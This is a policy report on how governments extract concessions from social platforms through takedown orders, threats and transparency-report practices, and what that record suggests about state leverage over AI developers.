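# What Social Platforms' Concessions to Governments Predict About State Leverage over AI Developers

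## What governments ask of technology companies

Governments regularly get technology companies to change what their products show, whom they serve and what they report to the police. In May 2025, the social network X began withholding more than 8,000 accounts from users in India on the Indian government's orders. X disagreed with the orders but wanted to keep the platform accessible there (The Week, *X says it blocked 8,000 accounts in India after govt's executive orders*, 2025). In February 2026, after a school shooting, Canadian ministers told OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to improve its safety rules quickly or face legislation (Reuters, *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures or be forced to*, 2026). Within days, the company promised to keep strengthening its criteria for reporting users to the police.

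Social platforms have been making concessions like these to governments for about fifteen years. AI developers, also called AI labs, are companies that train and offer general-purpose AI models. They have faced comparable pressure for only a few years, and it is unclear how far the platforms' record predicts what they will do.

In this report, a state is a national government and its agencies, while the members of the American federation are called "US states". Leverage is a state's ability to make a company do what it otherwise would not, by threatening a loss or offering a gain. A concession is a change a company makes to its product, policy or conduct because a state demanded it, whether or not the law required it. A company's home state is the country where it is based, and a host state is any other country where it does business. X and OpenAI are both American, so India and Canada were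 acting as host states.

Officials can also press a company to do things they have no legal power to order, a practice Americans call jawboning. Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, describes it as the use of informal means to push others, usually private companies, into steps that officials either cannot compel or would rather not. Her example is President Kennedy, who in the early 1960s threatened steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to hold them to an agreement on prices. A scholar from the Hoover Institution (2025) gave a US Senate committee a wider definition that includes persuasion as well as pressure. But persuasion alone is a poor sign of leverage, because a company that changes its policy after being convinced has not conceded anything.

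### Three concessions and three demands

Platforms have mostly made three kinds of concession. In a takedown, the company removes or hides content at a state's demand, either worldwide or only for users who appear to be in one country. The second approach is called geoblocking, and X used it in response to India's demands. Notification means telling the authorities about a user or an incident, on request or on the company's own initiative. Localisation means placing staff, legal representatives, data, servers or a special version of a product inside a country, where they are subject to its law.

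States ask somewhat different things of AI developers than of social platforms. A model behaviour demand concerns what a model may, must or must not say or do. Pre-release access lets a state test a model before the public can use it. Account controls are rules on who may hold an account, such as identity, age or nationality checks, and bans.

Takedown orders are the closest match to demands about model behaviour, since both determine what people can read. But an ordinary takedown order covers an existing post, while a demand about model behaviour covers answers that nobody has requested yet. The Indian orders fall somewhere between the two. X complained that in most cases the government had not said which posts broke the law, and that blocking whole accounts censored future content as well as existing posts.

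Notification applies to chatbot companies almost as it does to social platforms, because chatbot companies also hold accounts and records of what people typed. Police in the United States and Britain had begun to demand chatbot logs by October 2025, when the Global Network Initiative published its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*. The Initiative is a forum of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics that works on free expression and privacy.

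Government demands that AI developers control who can use their products have a partial precedent in social media. *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the Canadian government introduced a bill in June 2026 that would make social platforms ban children under 16. There is no obvious precedent for a social platform's home government ordering it to screen users by nationality. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required the company to block foreign nationals even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government relented, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

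Governments ask AI developers for access to models before release, a request with no close precedent among social platforms. A new social network gives a government little to test, because the material that worries officials comes from users after launch. A model has its abilities when training ends, including some its developer may not know about, so a state can test them before release. Britain obtained an agreement for its AI Safety Institute to test models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic before launch. China requires developers to obtain a licence before they deploy a model. Medicines and aircraft are a closer comparison than social platforms, because regulators examine them before sale.

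Localisation can help a state enforce all three AI demands, though it matches none of them. The Indian orders threatened X's local employees with prison, according to Deccan Herald's *X says it blocked 8,000 accounts in India after government's executive orders* (2025). A company with no employees in India would have been less vulnerable to that threat.

### Hosting words and writing them

Most of these mismatches have one source. A platform hosts what its users write, and an AI developer's product writes the answer itself.

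When a government objects to a social media post, it can blame the author, and the platform can remove that fixed text without changing anything else. A chatbot generates each answer on request, and the wording may differ the next time someone asks, so a government that dislikes an answer has to ask the company to change how the chatbot behaves in general. The company also can't easily argue that someone else wrote the answer.

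American courts have not resolved whether the First Amendment protects a language model's output. Lyons (2026) recounts in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first US court to face the question was "not prepared", at an early stage of the case, to hold that such output is speech. The parties then settled. Lyons argues that the Constitution protects many chatbot answers. Until higher courts agree, an American developer that resists a government demand about its model's answers has less certain legal protection than a newspaper would.

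A restriction on an AI model can also reach further than one on a social media post. The same model can run the developer's own chatbot, a bank's customer service tool and another company's coding assistant. A refusal built into the model can appear in all of them, and the companies using it may struggle to override it. This is a central worry in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Platforms found a less restrictive way to obey national speech laws by geoblocking a post in one country and leaving it up everywhere else. The Board doubts that AI companies have learned from the platforms' experience.

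### Where a developer can change an answer

How far a restriction spreads depends on where the developer puts it. The developer can put it in one of six places, which differ considerably in cost and permanence.

The earliest stage a government can target is the training data, the text from which a model first learns. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) compares the main ways of shaping a model and rates this one the most expensive and the deepest. A model cannot state a fact that was missing from its data unless later training or the user supplies it. Keyword lists can remove particular names and events, but removing a whole viewpoint takes a more sophisticated filter. States can also influence this stage without asking the developer for anything. Chinese censorship has shaped so much of the available text in Simplified Chinese that Western models reproduce some of its gaps when users write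 to them in that language.

Later training turns the raw model into an assistant. In one common method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer tunes the assistant to score well on those predictions. Other methods use written principles, which makes policy easier to change because the developer can edit the text without collecting new human judgements. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Changes at this stage persist from one conversation to the next, but they alter the model less deeply than changes to the data. Determined users can remove them with further training or find prompts that get around them.

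The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, hidden from users, that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Editing it takes almost no effort and has an immediate effect, but the results can be hard to foresee. Changes to the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, included a line telling it to be more "politically incorrect", and Grok then gave antisemitic answers and praised Hitler.

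A safety classifier is a separate automated system that screens a model's requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It can block harmless content or miss dangerous content, and the developer has to decide which kind of error it prefers. After the June export controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop a particular technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Classifiers can also block political content. Ball and Hackemann cite *Financial Times* journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

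Geoblocking and the account system change who can use the model without changing the model itself. Geoblocking relies on a user's apparent location, so people can often evade it by disguising where they are. An account check applies wherever the person is, but it works only if the company knows who the person is. Anthropic's shutdown in June happened because the company didn't know who its users were.

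Ball and Hackemann worry that developers will apply the strictest country's rules to all users to avoid the expense of tuning a model for each region. Their own comparison of costs suggests that this holds mainly for restrictions added during training. A developer that runs its own chatbot can cheaply give users in one country a different standing instruction or classifier. The worry is much stronger for models that other companies download and run themselves, because the developer controls neither the instructions nor the classifiers, and whatever it trained into the model stays in it.

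### The levers available to a state

The Global Network Initiative sorts government interventions in AI into five types and identifies whether each acts on infrastructure (chips, data centres, energy, data), model development or model deployment.

| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard governance | Binding laws, regulations and court rulings | China licenses models before deployment |
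| Soft governance | Voluntary standards, guidelines and principles | Singapore offers a voluntary testing toolkit, AI Verify |
| Investment | Public money, subsidies and tax incentives | Canada helps to pay for researchers' and smaller firms' computing |
| Procurement and usage | The state's power as a customer, and rules for its own use of AI | A US executive order of July 2025 reserves federal contracts for systems free from "top-down ideological bias" |
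| Diffuse and informal interventions | General policies that happen to affect AI, commercial diplomacy, jawboning | Missouri's attorney general, an official of a US state, threatened to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias |

This is a good overview of the means, but parts of it are already out of date. In 2025 the Initiative listed American export controls on chips, but for the models themselves it reported only that the United States had considered restricting exports of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. By the following June, the US government had used export controls to take two models off sale.

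Some entries are not leverage in the sense defined above. A subsidy with no conditions changes what a company can afford, but it becomes leverage only if the company has reason to think the state might take it away. The informal type is also very mixed. The Initiative includes both Britain's testing agreement and outright threats in it because neither rests on formal legislation.

### Orders, commitments and threats

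Government demands on technology companies differ in what backs them. A lawful order rests on a legal power and carries a penalty, and the company can usually contest it in court. India's orders to X and the export controls on Anthropic took this form. "Lawful" describes only the form, and a judge may still find that the official went too far. A negotiated commitment is a promise a company makes in talks that courts usually won't enforce. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic promised to give US government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with help from its own staff. A threat has no order behind it yet, and the company acts to avoid one, as OpenAI may have done in Canada.

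All three produce concessions, and one easily turns into another. Anthropic published its promises on 30 June, the day the government lifted its order, but described them as building on nearly two years of joint testing. It is therefore hard to say how many it would have made without the order.

The Canadian case has the same difficulty. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the country's AI minister that the company had already loosened its criteria for reporting users months before the ministers' meeting. She directly credited the ministers' request for one item, a point of contact for Canadian police, which is the clearest concession in her letter if the term is read strictly. The government still introduced Bill C-34 in June, which would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step' but safety advocates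 say more work needed*, 2026).

Informal pressure is even harder to trace. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* lists Meta's decision to stop fact-checking political speech as a success of conservative pressure on platforms, and describes the same effort moving on to chatbots. The timing fits, but a company may also use pressure as an excuse to do what it already wanted. Sometimes it is unclear even what a company promised. After talks with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the company would review cases it had already flagged and report any that met its new standards. OpenAI's spokesperson described the talks in BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* but did not confirm that commitment.

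## Why companies comply

A company that concedes to a state has usually decided that refusing would cost it more. Sombatpoonsiri and Mahapatra (2024), in *Regulation or Repression*, compared how the governments of India and Thailand pressed Facebook, X and YouTube over political posts, and they interviewed people who had worked for the platforms. One executive in India told them that "the cost of compliance may seem less than the cost of non-compliance". With a little more detail, that remark becomes a decision rule. A company complies when

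C + K < p × L

where:

- C is the direct cost of doing what the state asks, including engineering, staff time, users who leave in disgust and legal trouble at home. For an AI developer it depends heavily on where in the system the change goes.
- K is the cost of the precedent, meaning the further demands that the concession invites from other states and from the same one.
- p is the probability that refusal brings a sanction that compliance would have avoided. If the state would probably block the service anyway, p is small, however angry the officials are.
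- L is the loss the sanction would cause. It covers revenue during a block, fines, arrests of staff, customers who never come back and favours the state withdraws.

The favours belong in L because a benefit that the state can withhold works much like a fine. In 2016 Pisit Pao-in, deputy chairman of a media reform assembly appointed by Thailand's military government, called taxing foreign platforms "our leverage". He added that companies that accommodated the government's requests might get an exemption.

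Measuring every consideration in money is a simplification. Some managers won't weigh a colleague's arrest against revenue, and some owners would rather lose a market than be seen giving in to a government.

K is the hardest term to estimate. "No government feels that they don't have jurisdiction over Facebook," an adviser to large technology companies told Verdict, a business news site. Twitter, as X was then called, agreed in 2014 to remove content for both Russia and Pakistan, according to the same article. That fits the idea that concessions spread, though it doesn't show that one led to the other. A concession may even help a company elsewhere. In a 2006 post for the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, the author noted that Yahoo and Google had kept their China policies despite considerable pressure to change them. He took this as a signal to authorities worldwide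 that the two companies could "play by the rules". If he was right, K can be negative for a company that wants to enter many strict countries.

### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical example, a company earns 400 million a year in one country, and the government threatens to block it for three months unless it removes some content. A block would cost the company 100 million, and it puts the chance of one at 50%, so its expected loss from refusing is 50 million. Complying would cost 20 million directly, plus 18 million for the copycat demands it expects from other states. The company complies because 38 million is less than 50 million.

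If the company thinks there is only a 30% chance that the government will carry out the threat, the expected loss falls to 30 million and the company refuses. It complies only if it puts the chance above 38%. A small change in its estimate can therefore reverse the decision, which gives officials a good reason to sound determined.

Now suppose that a rival would use the three months to win over customers worth another 120 million, so that the block would cost 220 million. At a 30% chance of a block, the expected loss is 66 million, and the company complies. It would now comply at any chance above about 17%. In this example, the rival adds more to the expected loss than raising the chance of a block from 30% to 50% would have, since that would have brought the loss to only 50 million.

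The rule also covers concessions that may fail to prevent a block. If the chance of a block is 50% after a refusal and still 30% after a concession, p is only 20 percentage points. Without the rival, the concession saves an expected 20 million and costs 38 million.

Complying with Russia's demands may not have protected Apple's services there. Apple removed at least 98 VPN apps, which let people get round blocks, from its Russian app store in 2024 and 2025, while Google resisted more than 200 requests to remove such apps. Platforma's *Big Tech and Russian Wartime Censorship* reports that both stores stayed open to Russian users. The government still blocked Apple's FaceTime. Platforma concludes that Russia blocks a service mainly when a domestic substitute is available, whatever the company has conceded. This is an inference about motives from a pattern in one country at war, and Apple may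 have avoided penalties that nobody outside the company knows about.

### Why companies seldom refuse together

Suppose that two rivals with these same figures receive the same demand. The government has a 30% chance of following through, in which case it blocks every company that refused. If it blocks only one, the other picks up the 120 million in custom. Each company's expected cost, in millions, is then:

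| | Rival refuses | Rival complies |
|---|---|---|
| Company refuses | 30 | 66 |
| Company complies | 2 | 38 |

The 2 in the lower left is the 38 million cost of complying minus a 30% chance of gaining 120 million. Each company is better off complying whatever its rival does, so both comply at a cost of 38 million each. Refusing together would have cost them 30 million each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The real gain from refusing together is probably larger, because a government is less likely to block every popular service at once, which would anger more people.

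The companies could promise each other to hold out, but each would gain by breaking the promise, and a quiet concession is hard for the other to detect.

Twitter's experience in India shows what can happen when a platform refuses alone. In 2021 it carried out only part of a takedown order arising from farmers' protests, saying the government had exceeded its powers. That June the government accused it of failing to appoint a compliance officer and withdrew its legal immunity for what users post. Twitter risked becoming the only major platform without that protection. Meanwhile, members of the ruling party promoted Koo, an Indian competitor, as the more nationalist choice. Twitter soon complied. Koo appeared to be shutting down by July 2024, so a rival can be useful to a government without lasting, as long as it looks viable while the foreign company is deciding whether to comply.

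### How a state's power grows over time

The rule describes a single decision, but L and K change as a company settles into a country. Raymond Vernon's theory of the obsolescing bargain, from *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), describes one way this happens. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out its steps. A multinational company starts in the stronger position because it could invest in several countries and has money and skills the host state lacks, so the state offers it generous terms. Once the company has built its mine or refinery, it can't take the investment away, which gives the state leverage over the company. Local firms also learn the trade and could replace it. The state then demands more, from higher taxes up to full expropriation, and the original bargain becomes obsolete.

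The theory fit the nationalisations of the early 1970s, especially in oil and mining. It did much worse in manufacturing and high technology, where investments are smaller and easier to move and the company's knowledge is harder to copy. In the Mexican car industry, the state's power was greatest before foreign companies entered and fell once they built ties with local suppliers.

The theory needs adjusting for digital companies. *The Obsolescing Bargain Model and the Digital Economy*, an essay Abdurashitov wrote for the Russian security company Kaspersky, where he worked, points out that such companies can enter or leave a country cheaply and need few local workers or suppliers. He argues that the state's main lever is access to local data. He still expects power to shift towards states, though Kaspersky has its own interests in how governments treat foreign technology companies.

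Besides buildings, platforms can lose the audience and advertisers they have gathered in a country over the years. Facebook's Indian revenue passed a billion dollars in 2020–21 and has grown significantly since. Each year of growth raises L, so the Indian government gains leverage without doing anything.

*Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition* (Tan and Thelen, 2025) describes how the cloud companies behind AI, which once had few physical assets, came to have a great many. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, applies Vernon's theory to data centres and chip factories. After a company has built one, the host government can raise the tax rates it had agreed, reopen deals on land or power, or require the company to keep data in the country. India is still offering generous terms, and has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud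 and data centre companies. If the theory holds, its demands on them should grow once the data centres are running. The theory implies that India has much less leverage over a developer that only sells a chatbot to Indians over the internet, because that developer has invested far less in the country.

Small demands can also grow without any new investment. In the first version of the example, a threat carries an expected loss of 50 million and a concession costs 38 million. If the government asked for five such concessions at once under a single threat, they would cost 190 million and the company would refuse. If it asks for them one at a time and repeats the threat each time, the company accepts all five. A far-sighted company would include the later demands in K from the start and might refuse the first, but that is harder for a local manager who has to answer a ministry's letter this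 week.

Each concession also makes the next one cheaper, since a company that has already built the tools and hired the staff to remove posts in one country can remove a few more at little extra cost. *AI's Political Impact* describes a similar effect with requests for user data, in which more frequent requests make official access seem normal. Meta met 51% of the Indian government's requests for user data in the first half of 2021 and 68% in the second half of 2022. That increase may reflect the same effect, or the government may have got better at drafting requests.

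### Why threats are often enough

Threatening a company takes a government little effort, and if the threat works, the government never has to carry it out. In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) defines a threat of regulation broadly, as any statement or act by which officials with regulatory power imply that they want a company to change course, even if they never mention a penalty. He cites studies finding that informal pressure and threats changed companies' behaviour in industries as different as hedge funds, breakfast cereal and Swedish textiles.

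He argues that platforms are unusually exposed because they profit from laws that protect them from liability for what users post, and a government can threaten to remove that protection. He quotes the legal scholar Daphne Keller on "anticipatory obedience", in which platforms act early and so spare governments the need to pass a law. Officials can also work through third parties, as when Vietnam pressed local companies to withdraw their advertising from Facebook and YouTube.

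Much of this pressure is applied in private. The company that gives in has little reason to complain, and the person whose post disappears may never learn why. American law offers some protection against coercion by officials, but the Cato Institute (2022) found that courts' standards make vague threats hard to challenge. Lawsuits have failed when they argued that vague threats or mere requests made a platform an arm of the state. Álvarez Ugarte reports that courts outside the United States have not treated such threats as a constitutional problem.

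Most visible sanctions follow threats that failed, so counting blocks and fines understates state leverage. It can also rank states in the wrong order, because a government that never blocks a platform may be either powerless or so powerful that no platform refuses its demands.

Better evidence comes from comparing similar companies when only some of them are exposed to a threat. *Vertical Governance of Online Speech* (McRae, 2025) does this with Google in the role of the state. In 2022 Google tightened its app store's rules on removing violent threats and misinformation. McRae compared three similar social networks that were exposed to the change to different degrees, and found that Google's control over access to the store reshaped discussion on them. A government that can block a service also controls its access to users.

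### Companies that states need

Sanctions also hurt the government that imposes them, which lowers p, the chance that it carries them out. Some experts doubted that Thailand would ever follow through on its tax threat, because Thai businesses sell through social media and the country had no domestic platforms to replace the foreign ones. Disruption could have turned merchants and users against the government. Sombatpoonsiri and Mahapatra conclude that this limited Thailand's economic leverage.

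AI companies may be harder to replace than platforms. *AI's Political Impact* argues that switching between AI suppliers is so costly that governments take the possibility of a company withdrawing seriously, even if nobody mentions it. Regulators may also have to rely on the companies to explain the technology. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, give the example of Singapore, where technology made up 17.7% of the economy in 2024, and suggest that a company could deter strict oversight there by hinting that it might relocate. They also list what states can withhold in return, including electricity, chips and state-backed computing. Their case studies show that these moves are possible but not how often they work.

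Eden and colleagues found similar defences in older industries. A company can keep a host state dependent by supplying a steady stream of new technology, and a frontier developer that releases a better model every few months is well placed to do that. Home governments can also help. When Canada tried to take more control of its oil industry, the foreign companies defeated the programme by moving rigs out of the country, cancelling investments and getting the US government to intervene.

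However, how much a state needs a frontier developer is open to dispute. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) quotes the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, as saying that developing countries can get the benefits of AI by adapting small, cheap tools to local conditions. For those uses, a developer's threat to leave would give it little leverage.

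Governments can also make leaving a market more expensive by acting together. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that companies and governments have to balance the risk that companies will move to wherever the rules are loosest against the risk that each country will impose its own rules and split the market. He thinks this may push countries with similar interests to adopt common rules. A company facing such a group would have one large market to lose instead of several small ones.

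Leaving is much less useful against the home state. An American developer can leave Thailand, but it can't easily leave the United States, where it has its headquarters and most of its staff. The home state can also restrict the company's sales abroad. The export controls of June 2026 took two Anthropic models off sale everywhere, so L was the worldwide income from both.

### Predictions

If this account is right, the following should hold for platforms, and for AI developers too if the same leverage works on them.

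1. Companies yield more to states whose markets earn them more money. India got more from the platforms than Thailand did, and Sombatpoonsiri and Mahapatra attribute this partly to market size. They also credit India's sweeping legal powers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

2. A state gets more from a company that has employees within its reach. Facebook blocked a popular group critical of the Thai monarchy after its local team came to fear prosecution. Twitter, which in 2021 had no Thai office or staff, faced pressure that one interviewee called "not so intense". Facebook was also far more widely used in Thailand, which may explain some of the difference.

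3. Concessions come sooner where a rival stands ready to take the customers, and companies hold out longer when their rivals refuse as well. There should be a limit to this. If Platforma is right about Russia, a government with a good domestic substitute may block the foreign service whatever it concedes, and a company that realises this has no reason to concede.

4. Companies refuse more often where courts can quickly overturn an order or protect them from retaliation. Counting formal orders won't test this properly. Meher and Zhang (2023) used transparency reports from Google and Twitter and found that democracies remove as much content as autocracies. The difference was in the method, because democracies leave more of the removal to users' complaints and less to government requests.

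5. The more a state's own agencies and businesses rely on a company, the less often it carries out a threat. This can work against the first prediction, since a country full of devoted customers gives the company a lot to lose and gives the government a lot to lose as well. The two can be told apart by looking at countries where a service earns a great deal but has a close substitute. Leverage should be strongest there.

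## Takedown orders on social platforms

Governments send platforms thousands of takedown orders, and the companies publish counts of the orders they receive and the actions they take. This makes takedown orders the easiest place to start checking the predictions above.

### One order from start to finish

In August 2026 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator told Meta to restrict 183 Instagram accounts, Facebook pages and Facebook profiles, according to Meta's *Case studies*, a running list of notable requests. They had posted political satire, reporting on regional conflicts, and material that the authorities considered offensive to religion. Some belonged to media and activist organisations.

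The regulator was passing on an order from the public prosecutor. In other countries, such orders may come from a court, a ministry or a police officer. The legal basis was Article 6 of the Anti-Cybercrime Law, which makes it a crime to produce or send material that harms public order, religious values or public morals. The article is broad enough to cover almost anything on the list. Refusing could have brought criminal liability and fines, and Meta saw a smaller risk that the government would block its services.

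Many orders also set a deadline. One of the shortest is in the European Union's law on terrorist content, which gives a platform one hour after a valid order to make the material unavailable across the Union. X receives few such orders. Its *TERREG Report 2025* lists 3 accounts and 12 posts removed under this law in 2025.

Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* sets out a fixed sequence for reviewing requests. Staff first check the material against the company's own rules, the Community Standards. If it breaks them, Meta normally removes it everywhere and the review ends. Otherwise, lawyers check whether the request is procedurally valid and whether the material violates local law, and they can reject the request. If the request passes, Meta conducts a human rights assessment, considering whether the law is clear, whether its aim is legitimate and whether a narrower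 restriction would be enough. The assessment also covers "external risks", including blocking, penalties and the arrest of employees, which are the same threats as in the previous section's decision rule.

Of the 183 Saudi items, Meta removed 92 for breaking the Community Standards and geoblocked the other 91 in Saudi Arabia. Meta geoblocks ordinary posts only in the country where someone alleges they are illegal, but it takes down offending advertisements and Marketplace listings worldwide. Occasionally a state demands that Meta restrict a post everywhere under that state's own law. Meta opposes such demands and appeals where it can, according to its *Global restrictions*. X also geoblocks, based on where the viewer is, not where the author lives. It restores a post if a higher court overturns the order or the order expires, according to its *Legal request FAQs*.

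Meta notified the users behind the 91 geoblocked items. In most countries it also tells people which authority made the request. It lists seven exceptions, including India, Brazil and Hong Kong, and attributes them mainly to legal obligations and regulatory considerations. By default, X sends the user a copy of the request, where the law allows, before deciding what to do. The user can then go to court or delete the post. These notices help users who want to fight a request, but users also learn from them that a government is watching their account.

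Finally, Meta counts the restriction in its half-yearly transparency report and may send a copy of the order to Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The count excludes anything Meta removed under its own rules, so although all 183 items disappeared for people in Saudi Arabia, only the 91 geoblocked items belong in it.

### When officials cite the platform's own rules

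Officials can seek a post's removal without a legal order by reporting it as a breach of the platform's rules, as any user might. British police set up a unit in 2010 to report terrorist material this way, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, did the same in 2015.

A state that reports a post under the platform's own rules needs no law against the post. If the platform agrees that the post breaks them, it usually removes the post worldwide, without the legal and human rights reviews that a local-law request would go through. There is no order for a court to overturn, and the user learns only that the post broke the platform's rules.

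When a platform removes a post under its own rules after a government reports it, the removal may not appear in the platform's statistics on government requests. Meta's count of local-law restrictions leaves these cases out, and its figures on notices to users don't separate rule enforcement prompted by governments from enforcement prompted by users. Twitter's last report before its sale, X's *Removal Requests* (2022), excluded posts that officials had reported solely under Twitter's terms of service. Google includes requests to review material under its own policies, according to its *Government requests to remove content*, so its totals and Meta's measure different things.

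Automattic, which runs the blogging services WordPress.com and Tumblr, reports removals under its own policies separately from removals made solely because a government demanded them. In the first half of 2025, it received 171 government demands naming 4,012 sites that it hosts. It removed content for breaking its own policies in 85% of cases and solely because of the demand in 4%. South Korea sent 24 of the demands, but they covered 3,510 sites, and all 24 led to a removal under Automattic's policies.

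Most of these removals were probably not concessions in the strict sense, since Automattic would presumably have removed the same material if a user had complained. An official's report becomes a concession if it leads the company to stretch a rule or enforce one it normally ignores. Outsiders can rarely tell when that has happened.

### Volumes and rates

X acted on 82% of the requests to remove content that it received in the second half of 2024, according to X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024*:

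| Requester | Requests | Acted on | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 69,186 | 57,867 | 84% |
| Turkey | 11,107 | 9,514 | 86% |
| European Union | 3,831 | 3,464 | 90% |
| South Korea | 1,835 | 1,649 | 90% |
| All others | 11,047 | 6,944 | 63% |
| Total | 97,006 | 79,438 | 82% |

Japan sent 71% of the requests, so the overall rate largely reflects Japan's. India and Russia, among the five biggest requesters in 2021, are included in "all others". The gap between that group and the rest fits the prediction that companies yield more to states that can harm them more, since Japan and the EU are large markets and Turkey has fined platforms and slowed them down. But the governments also asked for different things, which could explain the gap just as well.

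Meta publishes the number of items it restricts but not the number governments asked it to restrict, so outsiders cannot calculate its compliance rate. It restricted over 27 million items worldwide under local law in the second half of 2025, down from over 35 million in the first, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Indonesia accounted for almost all of them. Indonesian law obliges Meta to find and block gambling content automatically, and the communications ministry reported only about 24,000 of the items restricted there, according to Meta's *Indonesia*. Meta restricted more than 31,000 items in India and more than 5,300 in Vietnam on the main grounds it lists.

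The Indonesian government complained in March 2026 that Meta had acted on only about 28% of the gambling content and false information the government had flagged, Fine Day Radio reported. A company can block tens of millions of items for a government and still have a low compliance rate by that government's count.

Google's figures depend heavily on whether they count requests or items, because one request can name thousands of items. In the first half of 2022, Russia's telecoms regulator sent 225 requests under a law against VPNs, covering 682,612 web addresses, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Reveals Surge in Questionable Removal Requests From Russian Government*. Google delisted most of the addresses, and it reports these requests separately from its main count.

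Governments sent Google nearly 330,000 content removal requests between 2020 and the time of the analysis in *Content removal attempts from Google this decade* (2025), by the VPN company Surfshark. Russia sent 64% of them, followed by South Korea and India. Some countries send very few. Bangladesh made 279 requests covering 1,023 items in the first half of 2025, down from 337 requests a year earlier under the previous government, according to The Daily Star's *Bangladesh made 279 requests for content removal in first half of 2025* (2025).

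Google's removal percentages also can't be compared directly over the long run, because Google calculated them by request before 2019 and has calculated them by item since. Kieran Maynard, who wrote the report's Greater China section for a decade, built a dashboard with a "removal rate" that also counts items already gone when Google looked, as Maynard explains in *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google*. That rate is a fair measure of how much of the content governments wanted removed is gone, but it overstates how much Google removed at their request.

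### Much of it is plainly illegal

Governments can fairly say that most of these requests have little to do with politics. In the second half of 2021, 96% of Japan's requests to Twitter cited laws on financial crime, drugs and prostitution. The United Arab Emirates reported 2,851 accounts for illegal sexual services, and Twitter acted on 2,335 of them, mostly under its own rules on spam and illegal goods. According to Meta's *South Korea*, most of the company's restrictions under one South Korean law in late 2025 came from automatically matching illegally filmed sexual content against digital fingerprints supplied by the regulator. Few people would want platforms to resist orders like these, and a high compliance rate on them is good.

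The argument is weaker where governments categorize their own requests. Russia told Twitter that 70% of its requests in late 2021 concerned suicide and self-harm, and 14% the sexual exploitation of children. Those labels may be accurate, but Russia was also making Google hide VPNs. Bangladesh said it had not asked Google to remove news or commentary unless it involved misinformation or propaganda, an exception that could cover a lot of journalism.

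Political requests can also matter a great deal even when they are a small share of the total. In late 2021, Twitter received 326 legal demands about verified journalists and news outlets, under 1% of all the legal demands it received. India made 114 of them. The company withheld 17 posts in response.

### What the rates leave out

A compliance rate of 90% could mean that officials send only valid requests, or that the company no longer checks them. A case in Turkey looks like the second. The Constitutional Court annulled an article of the country's internet law with effect from October 2024, but YouTube was still citing it in 2025 as grounds for removing content, according to *The Illusion of Transparency and the Digital Obedience Regime* by the Turkish free-expression group İFÖD.

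A low compliance rate can also mislead, because officials who expect to bargain can ask for more than they want. In August 2026 Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded that Meta restrict 100 Facebook pages and profiles linked to overseas political organisations and activists, with blocking among the possible consequences of refusal. Meta temporarily restricted 23 of them. That 23% rate would overstate Meta's resistance if the ministry had inflated its request.

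Some concessions reduce the reach of posts without removing them. The same ministry told Meta to adjust the algorithms of Threads, its text-based social network, to limit the spread of content about a 2025 traffic incident. Meta concluded that the content broke none of its rules, but it took the topics off the Trending Now list in Vietnam and left the posts up and searchable. Meta said it did this to keep Threads available there. The ministry's order is closer to a demand about how a model behaves than to an ordinary takedown, because it asked for a change in what the algorithms show.

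Informal contacts leave even less of a trace, since a phone call can lead a manager to apply a rule more strictly without producing an order to count. No report covers the posts people decide not to write after they receive a notice or see someone else's account disappear. If users learn what gets an account blocked and avoid it, the number of orders can fall while censorship gets more effective.

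### Twitter before and after its sale

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 after promising to protect free speech. The sale offers a rough experiment, because the owner changed while the product and the governments stayed much the same. In April 2023, Rest of World, a non-profit technology publication, used Lumen's archive to compare the periods before and after the sale. Its count combined content removal orders with requests for user information.

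Twitter reported that it complied fully with 808 of 971 requests between 27 October 2022 and 27 April 2023 and partly with 154, and it gave no specific response for the other nine, according to The Wire. The full compliance rate was 83%, compared with about half before the sale, as Gizmodo reported.

The design has serious weaknesses, the most important being its tiny sample. Twitter received 47,572 legal demands for removal in the last six months of 2021, so if the volume stayed anywhere near that, Lumen held about 2% of them. Twitter's stated practice was to publish the orders that had led it to withhold something, where the law allowed, so the archive holds few orders that Twitter refused. This bias would matter less if the practice stayed the same throughout, but outsiders couldn't check, because Twitter had stopped publishing its own reports, as Techdirt pointed out.

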